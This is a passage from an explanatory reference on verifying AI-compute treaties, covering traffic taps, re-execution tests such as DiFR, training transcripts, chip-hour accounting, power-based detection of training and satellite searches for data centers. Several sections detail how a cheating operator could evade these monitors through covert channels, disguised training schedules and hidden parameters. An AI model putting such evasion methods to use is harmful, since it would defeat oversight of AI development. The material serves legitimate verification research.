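Neither company appears to have published results from its racks, so there are no public figures for how many violations either system catches or how many false alarms it raises. David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote on December 1, in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. He says he is no expert, but nothing the two companies have published contradicts him. He thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers, and that these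 tools would let them reopen.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

The fullest plan for such a system is Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), in which Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes. Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to cheat, and that the verifier is another such alliance that wants to steal the prover's models. Technicians could add the equipment to existing data centers.

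Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The request would go through these steps:

1. **Recording.** The question travels over a cable into a group of a few hundred chips, and the answer comes back over the same cable. A tap computes a hash of each small batch of data packets. It does not separate this request from other traffic, such as file transfers and other customers' questions.
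2. **Commitment.** Only the hashes go to the verifier. They are a hash commitment: the verifier cannot read the contract from them, but the prover can no longer alter the record without changing its hash.
3. **Storage.** The prover keeps the full record, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
4. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a trusted cluster. This is a small, physically secured group of computers, inside the prover's data center, on which both sides allow confidential records to be checked.
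5. **Matching.** The prover supplies the records. The computers hash them again and compare the results with the commitments.
6. **Re-execution.** The computers run the declared model on the customer's question and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check whether the rules allow the model and what the customer used it for.
7. **Verdict.** At least three sets of computers do all this separately, one for the prover, one for the verifier and one for a third party. If they agree, one short answer leaves the room and both sides receive it. If they find nothing wrong, the answer may contain only the hashes that the verifier chose.

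Much of the engineering protects each side from the other's equipment. The verifier relies on the tap, so the prover will worry that the tap sends out more than hashes. A fiber splitter, which in its simplest form is glass fibers fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover can then hash its own copy of the traffic and check whether the result matches what the tap sent.

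A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses. The prover therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and forwards the hashes in batches or at random times. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover forwarded the right hashes. Both sides can examine a splitter under a microscope, and it contains no logic that could hide a backdoor.

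*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that works on similar principles. It estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and that the parts would cost comparatively little.

The trusted cluster is also hard to trust, because re-execution needs fast GPUs, which are too complex for either side to vouch for. Cankaya proposes that each side bring a very simple computer that it trusts and use it to direct an untrusted GPU. The GPU receives the customer's question but not the recorded answer, so even a GPU with a backdoor can't fake a match.

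If cryptography improves enough, the two sides might not need the room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its confidential inputs. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, 28 GPUs could prove about 3,000 answers a day. Models 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs, if the computing needed for a proof keeps growing with model size as it has so far. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which does not exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips, so he treats them as a backup plan.

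### What could get past the taps

Cankaya's example fleet has 200,000 GPUs and answers about 17 billion requests a day, or roughly one per GPU per second. Suppose 320 of the GPUs secretly ran a forbidden model, and the prover recorded their answers as the work of a permitted one. About 0.16% of the records would be false. By the sampling formula used earlier, 1,871 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Spread over 90 days, that is about 21 checks a day.

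Secret training is harder to find by sampling answers, because it may not produce any. The verifier would have to notice that the chips had answered too few requests for the hours they ran. Electrical measurements like those in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) might help with that.

A prover could also try to send data past the tap by radio, by sound or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers have a much better chance of keeping such hidden channels below about a kilobit per second than of eliminating them. That limit would stop someone from smuggling out a large model, because sending the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B at 1 kilobit per second would take about 205 years.

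But the same channel could carry 125 characters of text, or about 20 words, per second. Someone with a receiver nearby could question a forbidden model and read the answers as fast as it wrote them. The taps would therefore do more to prevent the theft of a model than its secret use. Cankaya leaves open how much harm a prover could do with so little bandwidth.

His design also depends on someone else to find undeclared sites. When a commenter pointed this out, he agreed that tracking chips was a very important problem that had to be solved first, but said it was outside the draft's scope.

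### Why honest answers differ

Re-execution is a difficult test to use because AI chips often get a different answer when they repeat the same calculation. They round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but add far more numbers. The order they use depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. The batch size changes from moment to moment with the number of customers.

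A language model scores every possible next token and then picks one. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change the pick, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same question 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always took the highest-scoring token and so added no deliberate randomness. A verifier who required identical text would therefore accuse many honest provers.

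DiFR removes most of the variation in two ways. First, the verifier uses the same seed as the prover. The seed is the starting value from which the software generates the random numbers that models normally use when picking tokens, so the same seed produces the same numbers. Second, the verifier feeds the prover's whole answer into its own copy of the model instead of having it write a new one. At each position, it works out which token the model would have picked after the prover's previous tokens, so one early difference can't make all the later tokens differ. This is also faster, because a chip can often process three to five times as many tokens per second when reading a finished answer as when writing one.

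The software picks the token i with the highest value of

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i,

where ℓ_i is the model's score for the token, g_i is its random number, and the temperature T sets the amount of randomness. DiFR then measures how far the prover's token fell short of the verifier's pick:

divergence = z(verifier's pick) − z(prover's token).

If both picked the same token, the divergence is zero. Suppose the verifier calculates a value of 7.31 for "river" and 7.30 for "stream". If the prover's answer contains "stream", the divergence is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "missile", with a value of 2.10, the divergence is 5.21, and rounding is a very poor explanation.

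A single token is rarely conclusive, so the verifier caps extreme divergence values and then averages the divergence over many tokens. To set a threshold, it first runs the declared model on trusted machines with every type of hardware that the rules accept. An average outside the range of these runs counts as a mismatch.

In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version whose parameters were stored with 4 bits each. For one model, it was less effective at detecting a small increase in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, when the honest runs came from both A100 and H200 chips, because differences between the chips widened the range of honest results and partly hid the change. The test worked well again when prover and verifier both used H200s.

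DiFR is therefore probably easier to use on a rack of H200s than in a data center with three generations of chips. Karvonen and colleagues also had customers of AI services in mind and mostly tested for wrong settings and software bugs, whereas a government that knew the threshold would try to stay just below it.

### Exact copies or close ones

Cankaya would rather have the trusted cluster reproduce the prover's answer exactly. Every difference a verifier tolerates gives a cheat some room to hide a message, and small differences could also cause the two sides' computers to reach different verdicts. He thinks exact repetition is possible if the prover records the type of chip, the model's parameters, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the service is running, so the prover would have to log one extra number at each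 step.

The cluster can use these records to repeat the additions in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has shown this for Qwen3 4B, a small model, using a program he has not yet optimized.

One commenter on the draft said this is a much bigger demand than it sounds. A single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break the match, vendors keep much of the software closed, and any update could cause problems. The burden would fall on honest and dishonest work alike, encouraging companies to move serious work to unmonitored chips.

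Cankaya replied that repeatable results under fixed conditions are already normal for inference, and that developers want them anyway because they make training more stable. The commenter agreed about inference but not about training.

Karvonen and colleagues agree that the verifier could look for an exact match if the hardware and software were fixed and the calculation did not depend on batch size. They expect statistical tests to remain necessary where these conditions are not met. A treaty could require exact records from new data centers and accept DiFR, a less sensitive test, at older ones.

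### Fault or violation

When the trusted cluster reports a problem, someone has to decide what it means. Cankaya distinguishes three cases. A prover fails the challenge if it cannot produce a record or if the record does not match its hash. This is harsh on a prover whose disk has died, but provers can keep backups. If the sets of computers in the room disagree, no answer leaves the room and both sides investigate.

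In the remaining case, which is the difficult one, the record is genuine but the cluster can't reproduce the answer. The prover may have lied about which model it ran. But a clerk or a program may also have logged the wrong software version, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case.

Honest companies make mistakes that would look suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It kept the software from picking the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. DiFR might well have flagged many of these answers. Anthropic would have said it knew nothing about the problem, but a company that was cheating would have said the same.

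False alarms could easily outnumber real violations. In some of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a verifier checked 3,000 samples a day at that rate and 0.1% of them were violations, it would get about 30 false alarms a day, compared with three real violations. Longer samples and a stricter threshold would help. Exact re-execution should produce fewer false alarms, but nobody seems to have published how often hardware and record-keeping faults would cause them in a large data center.

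An engineer could often narrow down the cause of a mismatch. If the answer matches when the cluster uses last week's software, the prover probably logged the wrong version. If every mismatch comes from one server, a technician can replace it and see whether the mismatches stop. A random memory error is unlikely to recur in the same place. Mismatches spread thinly over many servers would be more worrying if they stopped as soon as the verifier asked about them.

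This takes an engineer who has kept large AI services running and knows how they fail. The engineer may also need to see more of the prover's software than the two sides agreed to reveal. A prover could have good reasons to refuse, even with nothing to hide about this mismatch.

The difficulty of assigning blame also weakens the argument that imperfect checks are enough. Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only when the risk of exposure is acceptable. Such a prover will comply if

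chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

But the prover goes unpunished if the verifier blames a mismatch on a fault. If the checks expose 95% of violations and the verifier dismisses nine out of ten mismatches, the prover faces only a 9.5% chance of punishment. As the same commenter argues, a patient cheat could stay within the normal range of errors and wait until the verifier has seen enough false alarms to start ignoring mismatches.

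Cankaya wants extensive testing to find the usual causes of false alarms. The two sides would then agree in advance on a procedure that reveals more and more information until they can attribute a mismatch to error or malice. He leaves out the details of the procedure, partly because they are political. The commenter objects that the false-alarm rate is a property of the detector, which diplomats cannot change by negotiating. This seems right, because negotiators can't sensibly decide how many faults to forgive until engineers have measured how many to expect. Amodo and Lucid could produce a first estimate by running honest work on their racks for several months and counting the mismatches.

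The prover also needs a limit on faults. The verifier's computer could cause faults on purpose, and each one can reveal one bit of information, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Ten faults would reveal too little to copy a model, but they might reveal whether each of ten sampled records concerned military work. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate, above which they would suspect the equipment.

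### The builders and the caretakers

The people building these systems say they are short of staff. Their call for recruits lists FPGA engineers (who design circuits on chips that can be rewired after manufacture), data-center networking engineers, photonics experts and analog engineers. It also lists cryptographers, formal-verification researchers (who prove mathematically that a program or circuit does what it should), machine-learning systems engineers and hardware security specialists. The list includes people who build equipment for high-frequency trading, presumably because they know how to process network traffic very quickly.

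Most of these people would be needed before a system goes into service. The daily tasks in this table are inferred from what Cankaya wants people to guard and inspect.

| Trade | What these people would design | Daily work afterwards | Who could do the daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA engineers | Taps that hash traffic at full speed with little or no software | Swap a failed tap for a spare and record both serial numbers | Server technician |
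| Network engineers | A layout in which no cable bypasses a tap | Compare the cables with the approved plan | Ordinary official, with a network engineer for changes |
| Photonics experts | Splitters that leave enough light for very fast links | Replace splitters and send a random few to a laboratory | Fiber technician |
| Analog engineers | Sensors and jammers for hidden radio and power-line signals | Test the sensors and answer alarms | Guard, then an electronics technician |
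| Cryptographers and formal-verification researchers | The commitment scheme and the simple trusted computers | Check that no hashes are missing | Ordinary official with a program |
| Machine-learning systems engineers | Software that repeats the prover's work | Adapt it to new models and explain mismatches | The same engineers |

Guards would watch the exits and check seals much as they would after a chip count, and would also note every device that visitors touch. Cankaya does not rely on seals alone to protect against tampering. He suggests that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who watch one another, because a bribed inspector could do more damage than a faulty seal.

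The re-execution software in the last row of the table has to be updated for as long as the treaty lasts, because AI companies keep changing their models and software. An FPGA engineer is needed only until the tap is finished. A small central team could write the updates for many sites, though each side would want its own engineers to check them.

Some of the design work has barely begun. The gateway needs an "active warden", a device that removes hidden messages from the timing and headers of data packets. Cankaya says the most advanced one so far ran on a reprogrammable network switch, and that nobody has built one with its logic fixed in an FPGA. Network cards with their own processors would be easier to experiment with, but FPGAs would be more secure.

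The Future of Life Institute initiated a 2026 workshop in Berkeley on verifying international AI agreements. About 40 people attended, some of whom worked on policy. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a larger meeting in May, where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed a wider range of ways to get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

Funding may be less of a problem than staffing. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. He thinks a trusted cluster could be as small as three racks. With four eight-chip servers per rack, its 96 chips would cost about $2.9 million. After paying for those chips, the 1% budget would leave about $69,000 for each monitored group of 256 chips, to cover taps, sensors,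 storage and installation, before any wages.

Whether that is enough depends on how much traffic the taps must handle. Cankaya assumes in his cost estimate that total traffic is at most 100 times the traffic from customers' requests, and he lists the mix of traffic in AI data centers as an open question. A pilot on a working rack could start to answer it.

The shortage of people could be hardest to fix in China. Under Cankaya's design, each side trusts only processors made and assembled in its own country, so Chinese engineers would have to build their own taps and simple computers for use in American data centers. Participants at the Berkeley workshop found that almost nobody in mainland China was working on AI verification for treaties.

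## Checking a declared training run: re-execution and compute accounts

A verifier can repeat a customer's request to a chatbot in seconds, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, which is too much computing for any verifier to repeat in full. The verifier can instead repeat short stretches of the run to check whether the developer described it truthfully. It must also check that the data center had too few chip-hours left for a second, undeclared run.

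### The training transcript

The idea of verifying a treaty this way goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022). Shavit adapted a method that other researchers had designed for proving who owns a model. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model saved along the way. These copies, or checkpoints, also include the optimizer state, the running totals that the software uses to work out the next update. The check has six steps:

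1. Before training, the developer commits to the settings and the order of the data by handing over their hashes.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. At random moments, the firmware on each chip records a hash of the part of the model in its memory.
4. Afterwards, the verifier randomly picks some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
5. A trusted cluster loads the first checkpoint of each segment, trains on the declared data for the declared number of steps, and compares its result with the next checkpoint.
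6. The verifier inspects a sample of chips and asks the developer to match every hash on them to a declared run.

The chips' own records are the weakest part for now, because they depend on firmware that a government might be able to alter. The other steps can work without these records, but then the verifier has no direct link between a transcript and the chips that supposedly produced it.

The computation needed for the check depends on how finely the developer divides the run. Suppose the developer slipped prohibited data into 1% of the segments. If there are 10,000 segments, the cluster has to repeat about 300 for a 95% chance of finding a falsely reported one, which takes 3% of the original computation. With only 1,000 segments, it has to repeat about 260, or 26%. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, which favors short segments. But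 shorter segments require more checkpoints, and each can take up terabytes. At 5 terabytes apiece, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 50 petabytes.

Even 3% of a 10^25 FLOP run is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take the three-rack, 96-chip trusted cluster described in the previous section about 90 days.

A dishonest developer can also try to forge a transcript that leads to the real model. It knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the training. A simple trick is to declare a long run as several short ones, each below the threshold and starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed.

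Committing to the data in advance makes forgery harder because the developer doesn't yet know which states of the model the chips will record. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training. Researchers have fooled early versions of the method, and Shavit does not claim to have a secure one. He suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that a forger cannot prepare for all of them.

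### How close is close enough

The rounding differences that affect a chatbot's answers also affect training, where they build up because each step starts from the result of the one before. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of one small calculation that comes out as 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on an A100. A trusted cluster could therefore reject an honest run if its chips differ from the developer's.

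Developers can remove some of the variation. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, is meant to produce identical checkpoints when the same program runs twice on the same hardware and software, according to *CRIUgpu* (2025). For clusters with different GPUs, *Verde* (2025) describes a library that makes them all add numbers in the same order. This probably slows the computation somewhat, since chipmakers normally choose the order that runs fastest on their own hardware.

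The alternative is to allow a small difference. *SciCheck* (2026) compares the difference between the two results with how far the model moved during the segment:

error = distance between the two end states ÷ distance from the start to the repeated end state.

The verifier trains a model honestly, re-runs some segments of that training, and notes the largest error. It multiplies that error by a safety margin to get the tolerance, which also has a fixed minimum. If the largest error is 0.2% and the margin is 3, the verifier accepts errors below 0.6%, so a developer's segment with an error of 0.4% passes and one with an error of 4% fails.

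Someone has to choose the margin, and a wide one makes cheating easier. Ordinary rounding errors point in many directions and partly cancel out, but a developer could push the model slightly in the same direction in every segment. The developer might then make a forbidden change without failing a check.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a design for verifying privacy protections in training, accounts for deviations within the tolerance separately from outright cheating. The design also checks the run as it happens. A secure processor keeps the official copy of the model while the GPU does most of the calculation. The processor secretly chooses which steps to recompute and stops the training if a result is too far off. Because the processor is much slower than the GPU, it can check only a few steps. Under a treaty, both governments would also have to trust it.

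### Code that only looks like training

A successful re-execution shows that the declared code turns one checkpoint into the next, but it does not show that the code does ordinary training. Suppose a developer trains a forbidden model elsewhere, hides its parameters in a file that looks like training data, and declares a program that gradually copies them into a new model. The trusted cluster would reproduce every checkpoint, so re-execution alone would not reveal the forbidden training.

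Baker and colleagues propose making developers divide their training code into functions with fixed jobs. One function runs the model on some data and measures how wrong it was. Another calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. A third uses the gradients to update the parameters:

new parameters = old parameters + u(all gradients so far).

The update rule u has to be simple, for example under 10,000 characters of Python, so that nobody can hide a model in it. The verifier runs each function in isolation and can replace the gradient calculation with its own. Anyone cheating would then have to hide the trick in the first function, where the auditors could focus.

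Code in this form might run slowly, so the developer could also submit the fast version it says it used. The cluster would check that both versions give similar results and use the fast one to estimate how many chip-hours the run needed.

Data is harder to standardize. A verifier could measure how well an existing model predicts the developer's text, since the model should predict a file of disguised parameters very poorly. An AI system could also search the data for suspicious patterns. But legitimate datasets also contain unusual text, including rare languages, new kinds of computer-generated text and a lot of junk. A cheating developer might even publish a dataset with a hidden message in it and later train on it as if it were an innocent public source. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing only public datasets that are old enough to make this impractical, though models trained on old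 data would be worse.

### A month's account for 10,000 chips

The verifier also needs compute accounting, because none of these checks would reveal a second training run that the developer never declared. Baker and colleagues propose counting active chip-hours with an electricity meter on the power supply to each server, protected by seals and cameras.

In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s can supply 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the meters show that chips were idle or switched off for 600,000 of these. The owner declares inference that took 2.4 million chip-hours and a training run of 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP. To convert the training run into chip-hours, the verifier uses

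chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (a chip's maximum FLOP per hour × utilization).

Utilization is the share of their maximum speed that the chips achieved. The owner says it was 40%, the figure used in most of this reference's calculations. The verifier suspects it was 50%.

| Chip-hours | At 40% utilization | At 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 | 7,200,000 |
| Idle or switched off | 600,000 | 600,000 |
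| Declared inference | 2,400,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Declared training | 4,000,000 | 3,200,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **200,000** | **1,000,000** |
| FLOP possible in the unexplained time | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 |

If the owner is right, the unexplained time is too short for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold among the proposed bans, but long enough to exceed the same treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models. The verifier would also have to add up the gaps from month to month, because four such months would be enough for 10^24 FLOP.

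If the verifier is right, the owner could have broken the ban in a single month. The meters and logs are the same whether or not the verifier is right, so more careful bookkeeping couldn't settle the question. If the ban were set at 10^27 FLOP, neither gap would matter much.

Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume that training was efficient, because assuming low efficiency would let a cheater hide extra chip-hours. They note that developers commonly reach about 50% utilization in training, but the figure can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. But an honest company that achieved only 40% would be unable to account for a million chip-hours. The verifier could base its assumption on similar clusters, or help the company become more efficient. Governments might dislike helping a rival train models faster, though the possible gains are limited.

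### Calculations done twice

An engineer who saw low utilization would first check whether the developer was recalculating intermediate results to save memory, which would be an innocent explanation. During training, the model processes data in a forward pass, and then the software calculates the gradient in a backward pass. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed.

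A backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as a forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). A training step without recalculation therefore takes as many FLOP as three forward passes, and repeating the whole forward pass raises this to four. If a developer declares a run as 10^25 FLOP without counting the repeated pass, the chips actually perform about 1.33 × 10^25.

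Suppose the developer reports 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Repeating the full forward pass once in every step would not account for that many. The chips would also have had to repeat another half of a forward pass in every step, or redo a lot of work lost to crashes. Either is possible, but an engineer should ask to see the code and the crash logs.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between model FLOP, which leave out repeated calculations, and hardware FLOP, which include them. A treaty has to specify which it limits. If training above 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP were banned, the run with one recalculation would comply when measured in model FLOP but not in hardware FLOP. In the monthly account, 40% utilization in model FLOP would mean 53% in hardware FLOP, so an owner who said the cluster was busy and well run could be telling the truth.

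The owner could also lie by claiming to recalculate everything while storing the results. It can then hide 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP behind a declared run of 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the lowest threshold proposed for a ban. If the verifier believed the claim of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the owner could hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

A treaty could cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. A cap of 1 would be simple, but it would rule out recomputation and so make training much less efficient. That cap would work better for inference, where the two are normally equal.

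### How much computing a power meter can rule out

An auditor can start with the electricity bill. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers have a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, but in tests cited by *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), they peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training. At that peak, 1,250 servers would draw 10.5 megawatts, compared with 12.75 at their rated power. An auditor who used the rated figure could overlook more than 260 extra servers, which would hold over 2,000 chips.

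Measuring the power correctly still doesn't reveal the number of calculations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the energy that a meter records into three parts:

total energy = declared work + hidden work + overhead.

The verifier sees only the total energy used, and the owner can change how much each calculation uses. On an A100, an operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules, a 25-fold range. Most of the difference came from the number format, because less precise numbers need less energy. The values mattered too, since multiplying by zero takes little energy. An owner could do its declared work in the way that uses the least energy, let the verifier think it used more, and use the difference for other work.

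In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the whole period using the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work can use a faster format. If the declared work takes 42% of the time, hidden work running twice as fast in the other 58% amounts to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

That figure combines the worst value of each quantity, and a real chip may not be able to reach them all at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 when they let the verifier repeat the declared work under the observed conditions and added other restrictions.

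The 5.9% figure comes from laboratory measurements of individual A100s and assumes a perfect meter, so it may not carry over to a hall of H100s. If it did, 5.9% of the maximum output of 10,000 chips over a month would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a tightly restricted power check would then be too weak on its own to enforce the lowest proposed ban, though it could be useful for a ban at 10^25 FLOP or above.

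### Telling training from inference

The accounts would matter less if a verifier could recognize training directly. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that training would be difficult to recognize from power use if a government was trying to hide it, but later experiments are more encouraging.

When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging updates, which takes less power. As a result, the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a program that tracks this rhythm even when its pace drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large training run.

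The meter can be fairly simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the program detected only 33% of runs. An electricity bill doesn't help, because it gives only a monthly total.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to disguise training. Only one, varying the amount of work between exchanges by extreme amounts, hid most of the five-minute periods, reaching 73% in its strongest form. Over a full day, the program still detected 87% of the runs, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1%.

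The disguise also made training less efficient. In a test on a small language model with 30 million parameters, reaching the same result took 93% more computation. If the same were true of a large model, matching an ordinary run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.3 million chip-hours instead of 700,000, which would leave a much larger gap in the monthly account.

However, the power readings did not come from a real data center, and the researchers used their own model of inference. An operator could also smooth the rhythm with batteries, which some data centers may install anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then have to put its meter between the batteries and the chips. Some ordinary work has a similar rhythm, including large batches of inference and training that the treaty permits. A detection is therefore only a reason to investigate, and a specialist would have to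 compare it with what the site had declared.

A sensor closer to the chip gives more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 10 million readings a second. Their program used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The AI workloads used 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

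Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. In each test, they trained their program on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four tests. In the hardest test, the operator updated only a small set of added parameters and ran decoy inference between updates, and the program caught 48% to 88%. Looking for a brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. But they added this rule after seeing the disguise, and another operator may find a way to hide the dip.

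The probes would also be a burden to install. A verifier would have to clamp one onto the power supply of every chip it wanted to watch, or move a few between randomly chosen servers and make sure the owner could not predict where they would go.

Chips already report their power use, temperature and memory use, and relying on these readings would avoid the need for probes. Rahman and Tajdari used them to recognize training on nine models of GPU, with 98.2% accuracy overall and 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised work. Before they added disguises, the method misclassified about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 chips doing no training would produce about 300 false alarms each time the verifier checked every chip. The method also assumes that the owner can't falsify the readings, which today's chips don't guarantee against a government.

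All three experiments tested only disguises that researchers had thought of, and a government would have more time, money and secrecy to find a better one. It could also combine disguises, such as by using batteries to hide the rhythm from the building's meter and choosing calculations that use less energy to keep the total down. Power readings are therefore better as a check on other evidence than as proof of what the chips were doing.

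### What an auditor can settle

An ordinary auditor could do much of the work on the monthly account. The auditor would compare the number of servers with purchase records, the meter readings with the electricity bill, and the idle time with repair logs. Customers' invoices should roughly match the amount of declared inference. The auditor could also resolve some discrepancies without an engineer, such as 200,000 unexplained chip-hours that turn out to be a maintenance shutdown somebody forgot to log.

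The auditor could also run a re-execution program and check whether a segment passed. Electricians could install the meters. An inspectorate could recruit signal-processing specialists for the power readings. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their tracking method from sonar and searches for gravitational waves, so people in other fields already know how to use it.

Few people have the expertise to assess why a training run reached 40% utilization rather than 50%. Someone who has managed large runs can ask whether the network was too slow, how often chips failed, and why the developer divided the model among them as it did. They would also notice if a developer claimed 50% extra calculation, which is more than full recalculation needs, or if a strange piece of code had no sensible purpose. A general software engineer could follow the code but probably wouldn't know which peculiarities are normal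 at this scale.

Shavit roughly estimated that 232 inspectors could detect secret training runs of 10^25 FLOP by inspecting chips for records of them. He assumed there were 10 million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100. Each inspector would check 1,000 chips a year, mostly by confirming serial numbers, reading logs and looking for damage. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would take about ten times as many inspectors by the same formula. The estimate does not include the engineers who would judge the transcripts.

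### What domestic law asks for

Governments that already regulate by computing power have mostly left this judgment to the developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings the extra duties mentioned earlier. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 let the developer estimate the total from its hardware or from the model's design. In simplified form, the estimate from hardware is

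FLOP = chips × hours × maximum FLOP per hour × utilization,

and for most language models, the estimate from the design is approximately

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 operations by this formula, just above the threshold. The 6 covers two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the formula leaves out recalculation. An official can check either sum with a calculator, but would need the transcripts and meters described above to check whether the developer really used 17 trillion tokens or reached 40% utilization.

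The 2023 US executive order set a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and also required developers to report their cybersecurity and risk management practices.

Illinois's annual audits, due to start in 2028, could bring in outside checks, but they would help verify computing limits only if auditors could see cluster logs and power readings as well as written safety procedures. An auditor registry like California's would be most useful to a treaty body if it showed which auditors had run a large training cluster.

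## Searching for undeclared data centers: Epoch AI's survey and national intelligence

An auditor can check a data center's accounts only if its owner has declared it or somebody else has found it. Much of the public evidence on how to find data centers comes from Epoch AI, the institute that compiled the ledger of chip owners. Its researchers look for large AI data centers around the world and estimate each one's computing power from satellite images, permits and company statements. Ben Cottier has written or co-written most of its recent publications on these searches, and a trained imagery analyst has helped as a research fellow.

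Epoch AI's survey has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered 15% of the world's AI chips, according to a figure cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of 45% for November 6, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The survey now includes 99 sites, whose computers can draw 15.7 gigawatts, an average of about 159 megawatts per site.

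Most of the remaining 55% is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also warns that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power. The survey is therefore good evidence that a small team can find enormous buildings, many of which their owners advertise, but much weaker evidence that it could find a 10-megawatt site whose owner wants to avoid attention.

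### From a rumor to a number of chips

The search usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find data centers by chance. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across one of Amazon's and one of Microsoft's.

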